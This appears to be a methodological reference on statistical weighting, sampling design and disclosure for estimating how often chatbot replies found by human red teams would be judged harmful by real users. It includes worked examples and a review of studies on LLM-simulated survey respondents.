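After collecting ratings, an evaluator can still correct for differences between the testers and the users. She can give some testers' answers more weight than others', or fit a model that predicts how a different mix of people would have answered. Both methods require information about the testers and the users, and neither can correct directly for a trait she didn't record.

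### Poststratification

Poststratification sorts the testers into groups after recruitment and gives everyone in a group the same weight:

weight = group's share of users / group's share of testers.

Of the 400 testers in the running example, 70 percent used AI frequently, compared with 40 percent of the chatbot's users. If the evaluator recorded AI use and the company can supply the 40 percent, each frequent user gets a weight of 0.4/0.7 ≈ 0.57 and each occasional user a weight of 0.6/0.3 = 2.0. Of the 280 frequent users, 56 flagged the conversation, as did 60 of the 120 occasional users. The weighted estimate is

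(56 × 0.57 + 60 × 2.0) / 400 ≈ 38%,

which is the true figure, nine points above the raw 29 percent.

The correction costs some precision, because the result now depends heavily on the 120 people who count double. The survey statistician Leslie Kish devised the usual measure of this cost:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights.

The effective sample size here is 400² / (280 × 0.57² + 120 × 2²) ≈ 280. The 400 weighted answers are therefore as precise as 280 from a simple random sample, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 5.7 points.

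Weighting reduces the precision of good surveys too. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points for a survey of 9,750 people conducted in May and June of that year, the same margin as a simple random sample of about 4,900.

Kish's figure measures only precision. It would still be 280 if the weighted estimate were badly wrong, as it could easily be. Suppose 60 percent of occasional users at large would flag the conversation, and not the 50 percent seen among testers. The true figure for all users is then

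0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 60% = 44%.

Weighting moves the estimate from 29 to 38 percent, closing 9 points of the 15-point gap. The other 6 points remain because the occasional users who joined the team were harder to upset than those who didn't, and no weight based on AI use can correct for that. The evaluator would report a range of about 32.3 to 43.7 percent, just below the true value of 44 percent.

She also needs the right target. If frequent users were really 50 percent of all users, the weighted estimate would be 3 points too high even if the testers in both groups were typical. The target can be wrong when the two sources define a trait differently. A tester who says she uses AI every day may be thinking of several products, while the company's records cover only its own.

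### Raking to several traits

Poststratifying on several traits at once requires knowing what share of users has each combination of traits, but the evaluator often knows only the totals for each trait separately. Raking adjusts the weights to match one trait's totals, then another's, and repeats until all of them match.

Suppose 67 percent of her testers are graduates, and she also wants graduates to make up 43 percent of the weighted team, which is an earlier section's rough estimate of their share of AI users. The table shows the weighted number of people in each group at each step.

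| Group | Testers | After matching AI use | After matching education | At the end | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent users, graduates | 200 | 114 | 79 | 84 | 0.42 |
| Frequent users, others | 80 | 46 | 70 | 76 | 0.95 |
| Occasional users, graduates | 68 | 136 | 93 | 88 | 1.29 |
| Occasional users, others | 52 | 104 | 158 | 152 | 2.92 |

Once the weights match the user population on education, they no longer match it on AI use, because frequent users fall to 37 percent of the weighted team. One or two more rounds of weighting fix this. The effective sample size drops to about 240 because 52 people now count as 152.

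Raking keeps the testers' association between the traits, here a tendency for graduates to be frequent users. If that association is different in the user population, the four final numbers are wrong even though both totals are right.

Raking would not correct the estimate from the team in the section on recruiting, whose members under 30 were 90 women and 10 men. The team's totals for age and for gender already matched the users', so raking would give everyone a weight of 1 and leave the estimate at 39 percent, when the truth was 35. Poststratifying on the four combinations of age and gender would correct it, but each of the ten young men would get a weight of 5.

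### Weighting by the chance of taking part

Censuses don't record some of the traits that matter most for harm judgments, such as a belief that hate speech does harm. An evaluator can still weight on these traits if she has a reference sample, meaning a probability sample of users who answer the same background questions as the testers. These users don't have to judge any conversations.

Suppose the company draws 1,000 users at random, of whom 400 are frequent AI users and 600 are occasional users. The red team has 280 frequent users and 120 occasional users, so the ratio of testers to sampled users is 0.7 for the frequent group and 0.2 for the occasional group. The evaluator weights each tester by the inverse of their group's ratio. Scaled to average 1, the weights are 0.57 for frequent users and 2.0 for occasional users, the same as before.

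With a single trait, the method is just poststratification with an estimated target. It becomes useful when there are many traits. The evaluator pools the two samples and fits a logistic regression that uses all the background answers to predict the odds that a person is a tester rather than a member of the reference sample. The more typical a person's answers are of testers, the lower the weight that person gets.

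The reference sample also adds error. With 1,000 people, the 40 percent is uncertain by about 3 points either way, which moves the flagging estimate by about 0.9 points. Bias in the reference sample is more worrying. In Pew's February 2026 survey on AI, 87 percent of the sampled panel members responded, but Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports a cumulative response rate of 3 percent, counting people who never joined the panel or later left it. If the missing 97 percent are less interested in AI, weighting a red team to match the sample would copy that bias.

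Such a panel does have one clear advantage as a reference, because people can earn little by cheating on it. Pew Research Center calculates that someone running five AI accounts on opt-in surveys could in theory make $30,000 a month, while a member of its own panel earns about $22.

Weighting cannot account for people who never volunteer. If no one who finds slurs unbearable joins the red team, researchers have no tester with that view to weight more heavily, even if the reference sample includes many such people.

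### Multilevel regression with poststratification

Even traits that everyone records produce too many combinations. If 400 testers are spread over the 480 combinations of age, gender, ethnicity, education and region counted earlier, at least 80 cells are empty. An empty cell has a sample share of zero, so calculating its poststratification weight would require dividing by zero. A nearly empty cell can get a dangerously large weight. If a group is 2 percent of users and only one of the 400 testers belongs to it, that person counts as eight.

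The simplest remedies are to merge small cells with their neighbours or cap the weights. Both reduce noise but introduce some bias, because the merged groups may disagree and a capped group still counts for too little.

Multilevel regression with poststratification, usually shortened to MRP, estimates each cell's flagging rate from a model. The evaluator fits something like

log-odds of flagging = baseline + age effect + gender effect + education effect + AI-use effect,

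uses it to predict a rate for every cell, and then averages the predictions according to the number of users in each cell. "Multilevel" means that the model treats the effects of, say, the different age groups as related quantities, so it pulls an estimate based on few people toward what it expects from similar people.

How far it pulls depends on how many people are in the cell. In a simplified version,

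cell estimate = λ × observed rate + (1 − λ) × predicted rate,

where λ = n / (n + variance within cells / variance between cells), and n is the number of testers in the cell. Suppose the model predicts 40 percent for a cell, and 80 percent of the testers in it flagged the conversation. With variances of 0.24 within cells and 0.01 between them, the estimate is 47 percent if the cell has five testers and 67 percent if it has 50. An empty cell simply gets the 40 percent.

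This is sensible for most content, because four flags out of five is weak evidence that a group is unusual. It is a problem when a reply insults that group in particular. If 80 percent of the group really would flag the reply, the model underestimates how many of the people the evaluator most needed to hear from would object. She can reduce this error by including a term for whether the rater belongs to the group the reply is about, if she has enough such raters to estimate it.

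MRP also needs the most detailed population data of the four methods, because it requires the number of users in every combination of traits. Even with those figures, it relies on ignorable selection. In the version of the example where the true figure is 44 percent, a model that includes AI use estimates from the testers' responses that half of occasional users flag the conversation, so its overall estimate is about 38 percent, like those of the simpler methods.

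### A test with simulated raters

Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR) applies poststratification to AI training data. Eckman and colleagues calculate the usual weights, scale them, round them to whole numbers, and then copy the ratings of underrepresented people that many times. The simulation described near the start of this reference tested PAIR.

The PAIR study began with 3,000 tweets, each with 12 real ratings. It simulated a population in which half the raters were less likely than the real raters to call a tweet offensive and half were more likely. The shift ranged from 5 to 30 percentage points across runs. The representative set had six ratings from each type per tweet. One unbalanced set had six from the less sensitive type and three from the more sensitive type, and another had nine and three. In the six-and-three set, weights of 0.75 for the less sensitive type and 1.5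 for the more sensitive type restore the even split. PAIR scaled these weights to 1 and 2, so it counted each rating from the more sensitive type twice.

Eckman and colleagues then trained a language model on each set and compared its predictions with the share of the original raters who had objected to each tweet. On offensive language, the average error of the models trained on unbalanced ratings grew as the difference between the two types grew. The error of the models trained with PAIR stayed close to that of the models trained on the representative set. PAIR therefore improved calibration, meaning that the predicted percentages were closer to the real ones.

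Accuracy in labeling each tweet yes or no hardly differed between the sets. This makes sense because a model that predicts 29 percent when the true figure is 38 percent still identifies the majority view correctly. A developer who tests only yes-or-no accuracy could miss the bias that invalidates a prevalence claim.

For hate speech, which was only 16.7 percent of the labels, the PAIR-adjusted models performed much like the unadjusted ones. At moderate shifts, every other set gave a lower error than the representative set, which suggests the measure itself was unstable. Results were better on tweets that divided the original raters fairly evenly. Eckman and colleagues attribute the weak results to the rarity of the label and the way they built the simulation. Harmful replies in ordinary chatbot use are far rarer than the hate speech labels were here, so an evaluator shouldn't expect PAIR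 to work as well there as it did for offensive language.

Copying ratings also adds no new opinions. The adjusted set contains 12 ratings, but its effective sample size under Kish's formula is 12²/(6 × 1² + 3 × 2²) = 8, one fewer than the nine original ratings.

The more serious limit, which Eckman and colleagues acknowledge, is that they knew each rater's type. With a real team, PAIR corrects only the bias that the raters' recorded traits account for.

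PAIR and the other methods all need individual answers, so they won't work if the evaluator gives each conversation to five people and keeps only the majority's verdict. Majority voting also amplifies existing bias, as Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023) found in simulations in *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*. In the running example, five random users, each with a 38 percent chance of flagging the conversation, produce a majority for "harmful" 28 percent of the time, while five testers at 29 percent do so 15 percent of the time. Majority voting therefore widens the gap between users and testers from 9 points to 13.

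### When testers misreport their traits

Weighting on a trait assumes that people reported it truthfully, and paid panels give some members a reason not to. Suppose the recruiter is short of occasional AI users, and 40 of the 280 frequent users claim to be occasional to get in. The evaluator now sees 240 frequent users, 20 percent of whom flag the conversation. She also sees 160 supposedly occasional users, of whom 42.5 percent flag it, because the impostors judge like the frequent users they are. Her weighted estimate is

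0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 42.5% = 33.5%.

Because of the lies, her weighting makes only half of the nine-point correction. Worse, her diagnostics improve. The weights are now 0.67 and 1.5, closer to 1 than before, and the effective sample size rises from 280 to 343. Someone reading the methods section would think this team needed less correction than the honest one.

Weighting magnifies the error from bogus respondents who say yes to everything, because they tend to claim membership of scarce groups, which receive larger weights. One such respondent with a weight of eight adds eight objections to a weighted team of 400, or 2 percentage points.

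### How strong would hidden selection have to be?

An evaluator can't measure selection on traits she didn't record, but she can use a sensitivity analysis to estimate how strong that selection would have to be to change her conclusion.

Suppose that within each AI-use group, people who would flag the conversation are r times as likely to join the team as people who wouldn't. If r is 1, selection is ignorable. If r is one half, each tester who flags it stands for twice as many users as a tester who doesn't. In general, when a share q of a group's testers flag the conversation, the share of users in that group who would flag it is

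q / (q + r × (1 − q)).

The evaluator applies this to both groups and combines them using their shares of users.

| r | Frequent users | Occasional users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% | 53% |
| 0.8 | 24% | 56% | 43% |
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 38% |
| 1.25 | 17% | 44% | 33% |
| 2 | 11% | 33% | 24% |

These figures leave out chance variation, which adds several points either way.

The claim that fewer than half of users would flag the conversation fails if r is below about 0.58, meaning that would-be objectors are a bit more than 40 percent less likely than other people to join. That is quite believable for a job that involves reading abuse. The claim that at least a quarter of users would flag it fails only if objectors are nearly twice as likely as other people to join, which seems less likely. The data therefore support the second claim much better than the first, although the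 weighted estimate satisfies both.

Differences between groups can be even less sensitive to selection bias. In the earlier example, 60 percent of testers under 30 object to a reply, compared with 30 percent of older testers. If joining is unrelated to objecting among younger people, the gap would disappear only if older people who would object were less than 0.29 times as likely to join as older people who wouldn't. The evaluator could therefore be badly wrong about the size of the gap but still right about its direction.

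The evaluator can't determine r from this analysis. As a rough comparison, in Meng's illustration of the bias in the 2016 election polls, Trump's supporters were about 0.9 times as likely to respond as everyone else. That value of r would move the red team's estimate by only 2 points, from 38 to 40 percent, but selection is probably stronger on a red team than in a general poll. An evaluator who reports only the row for r = 1 treats her most doubtful assumption as a fact, and adding the other rows would take almost no effort.

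### Language models as missing respondents

If no Hispanic men over 65 volunteer, an evaluator can prompt a language model to judge the reply as a Hispanic man over 65. This method can produce any number of answers for any demographic cell, but there is so far only poor evidence that the answers contain information about the missing people.

*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, September 2026), a Pew study, compared simulated respondents with high-quality polls. It concluded that the simulated answers estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A chapter of the same study, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. Pew has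 a stake in this question because its work depends on interviewing real people, but academic researchers have found much the same.

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the traits of respondents to two large surveys, one American and one covering 63 countries, and had the models predict the respondents' answers. They compared the models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among respondents with the same traits. No model was more accurate than the table on the American questions, and on the international questions the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table.

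The models also greatly overstated how much identity shapes opinion. Politics explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67 percent among simulated ones. The models made gaps between groups two to four times too large, and larger models did no better. An evaluator who used such answers to support a claim about group differences could easily report that young and old users disagree about a reply when they don't.

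Chen and colleagues found that the models reproduced overall opinion reasonably well, which seems to conflict with Pew's conclusion. Part of the explanation may be that the models had seen the results in training, since both of their surveys are public and long-running. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes a test in which simulated answers were only about four points off on approval of Donald Trump, which pollsters measure constantly. The answers were much less accurate beyond such familiar totals, with errors averaging roughly 15 points for Black and Hispanic respondents. (Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the outcome.) Red teams ask about things like a chatbot's recent reply, on which nobody has polled the public.

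To fill an empty cell, a model must predict the answers of one particular group, which is the task it does worst. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. Giving every group the survey's average answer would have been more accurate than using the models' answers for each group. The models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Red teams already have too few people without degrees, so an evaluator would most want to simulate some of the people whom the models represent least well. Ratto's comparison also suggests that filling the cell with the average of the evaluator's own testers would be more accurate, and MRP usually improves on that average.

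*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) gives two reasons why this happens. First, text on the internet is rarely labelled with its author's identity, and a passage that mentions blind people, for example, is often written by someone who isn't blind. A model told to answer as a blind person may therefore imitate what outsiders imagine. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for a blind person's views on immigration, its answer mentioned not being able to see pictures of crowds at the border. Second, training rewards a model for producing the most likely text, so it tends to repeat a group's most typical answer and lose the disagreement within the group.

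A study with 3,200 people and four models from 2023 collected answers for each of 16 identities from members of the group, outsiders imitating the group, and the models. On questions about life in the group, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers for several identities, including non-binary people and people with impaired vision. Replacing identity labels with names that suggest the identity, or making the models' output more random, helped but didn't solve the problem.

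Their results were more favourable to simulation on labelling tasks, such as judging whether a message is toxic, where they found no such distortion. These tasks are the closest to what a red team's raters do. But identity made little difference to the answers of either people or models, so there was hardly anything to distort. The result therefore doesn't show that simulation would work for an insult aimed at one group, where identity probably does matter and where an evaluator has the most reason to worry about an empty cell.

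Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson accept that simulated answers may be useful in a pilot, or when the material could distress real participants. Red teaming can meet both conditions. An evaluator could use a model to find confusing questions or to choose which conversations most need human review. But she shouldn't count the simulated answers toward her sample size. Ten thousand of them would shrink the textbook margin of error to about 1 percentage point, but they would all be one model's predictions of how people who didn't volunteer would answer.

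## Choosing a design that can support a population claim

To make a prevalence claim, an evaluator has to reach some of the people who didn't volunteer, because simulated answers can't replace theirs. That costs more than filling quotas, and for some claims it isn't worth the money. The table compares seven designs.

| Design | Procedure | Cost | What it still assumes | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
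| Quota team alone | Volunteers fill quotas, then provoke and judge the chatbot | Low | For an existence claim, only sincere answers | Some people in these groups find this reply harmful |
| Weighted quota team | The same, plus questions on attitudes and AI use for weighting | Low | Volunteers judge like users with the same recorded traits | A model-based estimate, with a range for hidden selection |
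| Two-stage design | A red team finds replies and a random sample of users rates them | Moderate to high | Users who answer judge like those who don't | The share of users who would find these replies harmful |
| Probability panel | Screen a randomly recruited panel for people who use the chatbot | Moderate to high | People who join and stay judge like those who don't | Prevalence among a country's users of a popular chatbot |
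| Account-holder sample | The company invites randomly chosen accounts | Moderate | The same as the two-stage design, and that accounts match people | Prevalence among one product's users, and exposure if they rate their own conversations |
| Corrected quota sample | A small random sample corrects a large quota team | Moderate | The random sample is sound | An average over many replies, more precise than the small sample gives |
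| Random sample with oversampling | Invite members of affected groups at a higher rate, then weight them back | High | The same as other random samples, and correct records of who is in the group | Prevalence within a group as well as among all users |

The designs overlap. The two-stage design separates finding replies from judging them, and the users who judge them can come from a probability panel or a list of accounts.

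A quota team alone is enough to find failures. According to Research Live's *AAPOR sounds note of caution over non-probability online panels*, AAPOR's task force accepted volunteer panels for research that doesn't aim at precise population figures. Asking testers about their politics and AI use takes a few minutes, so an evaluator who already has a quota team should nearly always collect this information for weighting. Deciding whether to pay for random sampling is harder.

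### A hundred random users or 400 volunteers

Suppose 38 percent of users would flag a reply, and recruiting a random user costs four times as much as recruiting a quota tester. The same budget then buys 100 random users or 400 testers. If everyone invited takes part, the random sample has a standard error of

√(0.38 × 0.62 / 100) ≈ 4.9 points.

The 400 testers have the 9-point bias from the earlier example, plus a standard error of 2.3 points. Their typical error is

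√(9² + 2.3²) ≈ 9.3 points.

The random sample is almost twice as accurate with a quarter of the people. With ten times the budget, its error would fall to about 1.5 points, but the testers' error would fall only to 9.0.

If the testers' bias were smaller than about 4 points, the quota team would be the better choice. A bias that small is plausible, since the British polls of 2015 missed each main party's share by 3 or 4 points, though they used adjustments that red teams can't make. The evaluator doesn't know how biased her team is, so a random sample is useful partly because it protects against the possibility that the bias is large.

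### When random users don't answer

The comparison is too kind to random sampling, because it assumes that everyone answers. Suppose the evaluator has to invite 500 users to get 100 answers, a response rate of 20 percent. Among those who answer, 30 percent flag the reply, but 40 percent of the others would have. The true figure is

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 40% = 38%,

so her result is 8 points too low. In general, the bias is the share of people who don't answer multiplied by the gap between them and those who do. With chance variation included, her typical error is 9.2 points, and she has paid four times as much per person for the same accuracy as the quota team.

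She can calculate the lowest and highest possible values of the true share without assuming anything about the people who didn't respond. The share is 0.2 × 30% = 6 percent if none of them would flag the reply, and 6 + 80 = 86 percent if all of them would.

Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, propose reporting this kind of uncertainty alongside chance variation. They also show that a modest assumption can reduce it. One poll's margin was the 49 points mentioned earlier with no assumption about non-respondents, but 20 points if between 30 and 70 percent of them were assumed to support Donald Trump. For the reply, an evaluator might assume that the users who did not answer object at least as often as those who did, and at a rate no more than 20 points higher. The range would then be 30 to 46 percent.

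Readers can at least see that assumption and decide whether they agree with it. Weighting by age and gender also requires an assumption. Dominitz and Manski show that background information about respondents doesn't narrow the worst-case range unless the researcher assumes something about the non-respondents in each group.

### Following up the people who didn't answer

Random invitations have a great advantage over recruiting volunteers because the evaluator has a list of everyone who didn't answer. She can pick some of them at random and try much harder to reach them, with a phone call, a shorter form or a larger payment.

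Suppose she picks 100 of the 400 who ignored the first invitation. Sixty now answer, and 24 of them (40 percent) flag the reply. These 60 stand for all 400 of the people who were silent at first, so she calculates

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 40% = 38%.

If she pooled the 160 answers, she would get 34 percent, because the early responders would have too much weight. The standard error of the correct estimate is about 5.1 points. The worst-case range shrinks from 6–86 percent to 25–57 percent, because the people she has heard from now represent 68 percent of users instead of 20 percent.

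The estimate is still uncertain because the 40 people who ignored both attempts may differ from the 60 who eventually responded. If half of those 40 would flag the reply, the estimate is about 3 points too low. Even so, spending money on 100 reluctant users improved the estimate more than spending it on several hundred eager ones would have.

### Letting the red team find harms and users judge them

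In the two-stage design, each group does the job it is suited to. A red team might produce 5,000 conversations, from which the evaluator draws 40 replies. She then asks 1,000 randomly chosen users to rate five replies each, so every reply gets about 125 ratings. If 38 percent of users would flag a reply, the standard error of the estimate for that reply is about 4.3 percentage points.

If she picks the 40 worst replies, her percentages apply only to those 40. If she picks 40 at random from everything the red team's raters flagged, she can generalise to all the flagged replies, though not to ordinary use. Adding a few plainly harmless replies, such as a soup recipe, would also help. If 4 percent of users flag those, she knows roughly how many flags come from carelessness.

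Checking the quota team against a random sample also takes little extra work with this design, because the red team's raters have already judged the same replies.

Its main weakness is that users judge only what the red team thought to look for. Bejar (2023), who once led user safety engineering at Facebook, told the US Senate about a study of posts that teenagers had flagged as their most intense bad experiences. Half of them looked benign to his team. An embarrassing photo, for instance, may mean nothing to anyone outside the school. A random sample of other users would probably have missed the harm too, since they are also outsiders. Only the person who received the reply can report this kind of harm, which is a reason to invite account holders to describe their own experiences.

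### What a probability panel involves

An evaluator without access to a company's user accounts can hire a panel that recruited its members at random. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* describes how one such panel worked for a June 2026 survey.

Pew mails letters to randomly chosen US households, with some money enclosed, and asks the adult with the next birthday to take part. Nobody can join without a letter, and the postal file Pew draws from covers an estimated 90 to 98 percent of the population. For the June survey, members received an email and up to two reminders, and the few without internet access could get up to six phone calls. Pew paid members $5 to $20 each, with more going to people from groups that seldom answer.

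Of the 4,069 members Pew invited, 3,488 took part, a response rate of 86 percent. That figure leaves out everyone lost earlier.

| Stage | Share who continued | Left out of every 1,000 people approached |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the recruitment survey | 12% | 120 |
| Agreed to join the panel | 74% | 89 |
| Still active in June 2026 | 40% | 36 |
| Answered this survey | 86% | 31 |

The cumulative response rate is therefore about 3 percent. Some of the loss in the third row may be deliberate, because Pew Research Center also retired members from overrepresented groups. But the people who remain have agreed to several requests that most others refused, and the worst-case range for any result is 97 points wide. Pew has to rely on weighting, and it uses far more variables than most red teams could, including religion, party, volunteering, internet use and 2024 vote.

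A panel like this still has two practical advantages over an opt-in one. Bogus respondents are rare because people can't sign themselves up, and Pew removed only two people for poor answers. The panel's records also show who dropped out at each stage, so researchers can calculate the response rate.

The survey included 1,919 chatbot users, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. That is enough for a claim about chatbot users in general, but the sample shrinks quickly for narrower populations. Gottfried and colleagues found that about a quarter of adults use chatbots daily, so a survey of this size would include fewer than 900 daily users. If only 5 percent of adults use a particular chatbot, the survey would include about 175 of its users, and the margin of error would be more than 7 points.

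### Inviting account holders

A developer can avoid this problem by inviting its own users to take part. Instagram did this in the summer of 2021, according to slides that became public as a court exhibit (Instagram, 2024). It surveyed a random sample of users about 22 kinds of bad experience, such as bullying, unwanted sexual advances and seeing hate directed at others. To keep the survey short, it asked each person about only five of the 22, chosen at random. Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded* puts the total at 270,000 responses.

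For each kind, people could say it had happened in the past week, had happened longer ago, or had never happened. *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (Bejar, 2023) includes notes on an older company survey with the same three answers. According to those notes, without the middle option people would bring up older bad experiences and inflate the weekly figure.

Instagram also withheld that half-year's safety changes from some users and surveyed them. Comparing their answers with everyone else's showed whether the changes had reduced the harm that people noticed. Such a comparison can still be valid with a fair amount of nonresponse, because the same sort of people probably ignored the survey in both groups.

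A chatbot company could copy most of this. It could ask randomly chosen users whether any reply in the past week had upset them, or have them rate the conversation they had just finished. It could also link their answers to usage records, as Instagram did, and check whether heavy users were more likely to respond. OpenAI has already surveyed ChatGPT users and compared their answers with features of their conversations, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration*.

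Counting complaints is no substitute. In a 2021 email to Mark Zuckerberg, Bejar wrote that only about 1 percent of users with a bad experience reported it.

Users' own reports are the most direct evidence available of what they perceive as harmful. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has dismissed self-reported surveys as "notoriously problematic", according to Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026). His criticism has merit when surveys are used to count posts that broke the rules, since people misremember and don't know the rules.

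Good sampling doesn't prevent later mistakes, as the same survey shows. In the week before the survey, 51.6 percent of respondents had experienced at least one of the five issues on their form. But the survey's 22 issues included seeing too many ads and having the app crash, so this isn't the share of users who were harmed. Bejar also wrote in his email that 21.8 percent of users aged 13 to 15 had been the target of bullying that week. He later explained that the age figures he had received covered only people who reported some bad experience. Since 54.1 percent of that age group did, the share of all 13- to 15-year-olds would be about 12 percent, a little over half the figure in his email.

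Inviting every user does not produce a random sample. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by an AI in December 2025, and 80,508 people took part. That suited a study meant to collect a wide range of hopes and fears. A study estimating a percentage of all users would do better to invite 2,000 of them at random and put its effort into following up with those who don't reply.

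### Correcting a quota team with a small random sample

An evaluator who can recruit only a few randomly sampled users may be able to use them to correct the results from a large quota-sampled team, depending on what she wants to estimate.

Correcting the testers' rate with a random sample of users gains almost nothing for a single reply. If 29 percent of testers and 38 percent of randomly sampled users flag the reply, the estimated bias is 9 points. Adding 9 points to 29 percent gives 38 percent, which is the rate already measured in the random sample, with the same margin of error.

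It can help a great deal with an average over many replies. Suppose the testers rate 400 replies and random users rate 40 of those, chosen at random. If the variance between replies is 0.06, as in the earlier example, the 40 replies alone give an average with a standard error of about 3.9 points. Now suppose the gap between testers and users is fairly steady, with a standard deviation of 8 points from one reply to the next. The evaluator takes the testers' average over all 400 and adds the average gap from the 40. The standard error falls below 2 points. (Both figures leave out the error from having a limited number of raters.)

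If the gap varies from reply to reply, the correction is less precise but still right on average, as long as the 40 replies are a random sample and the random users answer. The gap could easily vary on a red team, because a team with too many liberals may object too often to racist replies and not often enough to crude ones. The evaluator would then do better to calculate a separate gap for each kind of content.

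Statisticians have developed more elaborate versions. In *Debiased machine learning for combining probability and non-probability survey data* (2025), the random sample supplies only background traits, and the method combines weights with predictions of people's answers. This is cheaper because the randomly sampled users don't have to judge anything, but it assumes ignorable selection. *Toward design-based inference for data integration* (2026) avoids that assumption by drawing a random sample from the people outside the volunteer group and recording their answers too, using the volunteers' results to help decide whom to sample. With 400 testers and 10 million users, though, nearly all the information about the population has to come from the random sample.

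A parallel random sample can also help catch bogus respondents. The polling company SSRS trained a program on answers from its randomly recruited panel, then removed opt-in respondents whose combinations of answers were stranger than those of 99 percent of panel members. The share of opt-in respondents claiming to receive three benefits that almost nobody receives together fell from about 7 percent to 3 percent. Training the program on the opt-in answers alone worked much less well, since bogus answers don't look strange in a sample full of them. SSRS sells access to its panel, so it has a financial interest in this finding, but it acknowledges that the cleaned sample still didn't match the random one.

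### Small groups

If disabled people are 2 percent of users, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 20 of them, and the margin of error for the group will be about 22 points. The evaluator can reduce that margin by oversampling, which means inviting disabled users at a higher rate than others. With 200 disabled users and 800 others, the group's margin falls to about 7 points. To calculate the overall figure, the evaluator gives each disabled user a weight of 0.1 and everyone else a weight of about 1.2. The overall figure is then about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 830, a small loss of precision in exchange for being able to report on the group.

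Pew did this in its June survey by inviting every non-Hispanic Asian member of the panel, whose ethnicity it already knew, and weighting them back to their share of the population. A chatbot company usually doesn't know which users are disabled or gay, and there are good reasons for it not to keep such a list, so it has to ask. Finding 200 people in a group that makes up 2 percent of users means getting answers from about 10,000 users, which takes 50,000 invitations at a 20 percent response rate. A company with millions of users can send that many, but an outside evaluator probably can't.

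The affordable alternative is to recruit through community groups. GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy organisation, and two partners surveyed people in 2025 about harm on Facebook and Meta's other platforms, recruiting through sponsoring organisations' emails and social media accounts to reach those most at risk. One in six respondents reported being a victim of gender-based or sexual violence on the platforms. The survey strongly supports an existence claim and is a good source of harms to investigate. It can't show how common those harms are among LGBTQ users, because people on an advocacy group's mailing list are likely to be more aware of the issue than others, and may have answered because something had happened to them.

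### Countries without good sampling lists

Pew's method depends on a nearly complete list of addresses, which many countries don't have. Survey organisations there often pick small areas at random, send staff to list the homes in each, and choose homes from that list. This works, but it is slow and expensive, and a home visit is an awkward way to ask about a chatbot.

A list of accounts covers every country where the product is available, so it is often the best option. Outside evaluators can ask the company to send the invitations. The list works less well where people share phones or use the chatbot without signing in. The evaluator also needs a version of the survey in each language.

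Comparing countries requires extra care because nonresponse can create false differences. Suppose users in two countries object equally often, and in both, people who answer object 10 points less often than people who don't. If 40 percent answer in the first country and 10 percent in the second, the first result will be 6 points too low and the second 9 points too low, so the evaluator would report a 3-point difference that doesn't exist.

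### Showing harmful replies to people who didn't ask for them

Testers sign up to read abuse for pay, but a randomly chosen user may have opened the app only for an ordinary task such as planning a holiday. Under AAPOR's code, researchers should avoid methods that may harm or humiliate participants, let people skip any question or withdraw, and take particular care with minors.

This requires at least an honest content warning, which will drive away some of the people most likely to object. The evaluator can keep the warning and report its effect. Suppose 400 users open the survey, 60 stop at the warning, and 119 of the remaining 340 (35 percent) flag the reply. The figure for all 400 is then between 30 and 45 percent, depending on what the 60 would have said. She can also ask people who stop to give their reason with one click. If someone answers that the material sounds too upsetting, that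 is useful information, and they can give it without reading the material.

Other precautions are easy to take. The evaluator can ask each person to rate a handful of replies instead of 50, and show the worst ones to fewer people. The evaluator can also describe the most disturbing material in a sentence instead of showing it, although people may react differently to a description than to the reply itself. Asking about past experiences, as Instagram did, adds no new exposure, and it is the only approach suitable for teenagers. Instagram's survey included 13-year-olds, and it is hard to see how a company could justify showing them new examples of what it was asking about.

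Some content will not be acceptable to show to any random sample of people. The evaluator should then use trained testers who understand what they will see, and give up the prevalence claim.

### What to disclose

Polling organisations have had decades to work out what readers need to know about a sample. AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) lists twelve things that its members must publish with their results. Most AI developers aren't members, but they can still follow the list.

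| AAPOR asks for | For a red team, this would include |
|---|---|
| Sponsor and researcher | Whether the chatbot's developer paid for the study |
| Exact wording and context | The harm question, the content warning and the instructions |
| Population | "Adults who used the chatbot in June", not "the public" |
| Recruitment | The supplier, the quotas, and whether testers volunteered |
| Incentives | How much testers earned, and whether per hour or per task |
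| Numbers and dates | Human respondents from each source, and when they answered |
| Weighting | Each trait used, and where the population figures came from |
| Quality checks | How many people the evaluator removed, and why |
| Use of AI | Whether a model chose or rated any conversations, and who checked its work |

AAPOR requires researchers to disclose when a supplier withholds information about recruitment. Its code also requires members to provide further details within 30 days of a request, including the number of people behind each subgroup result and the counts needed to calculate a participation rate. The code reserves the words "poll" and "survey" for data that come mainly from humans, so an evaluator couldn't use them for a study of simulated users.

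### When to give a margin of error

A study that uses a random sample should report a margin of error that accounts for weighting. It should also report the response rate, because the margin of error doesn't cover nonresponse.

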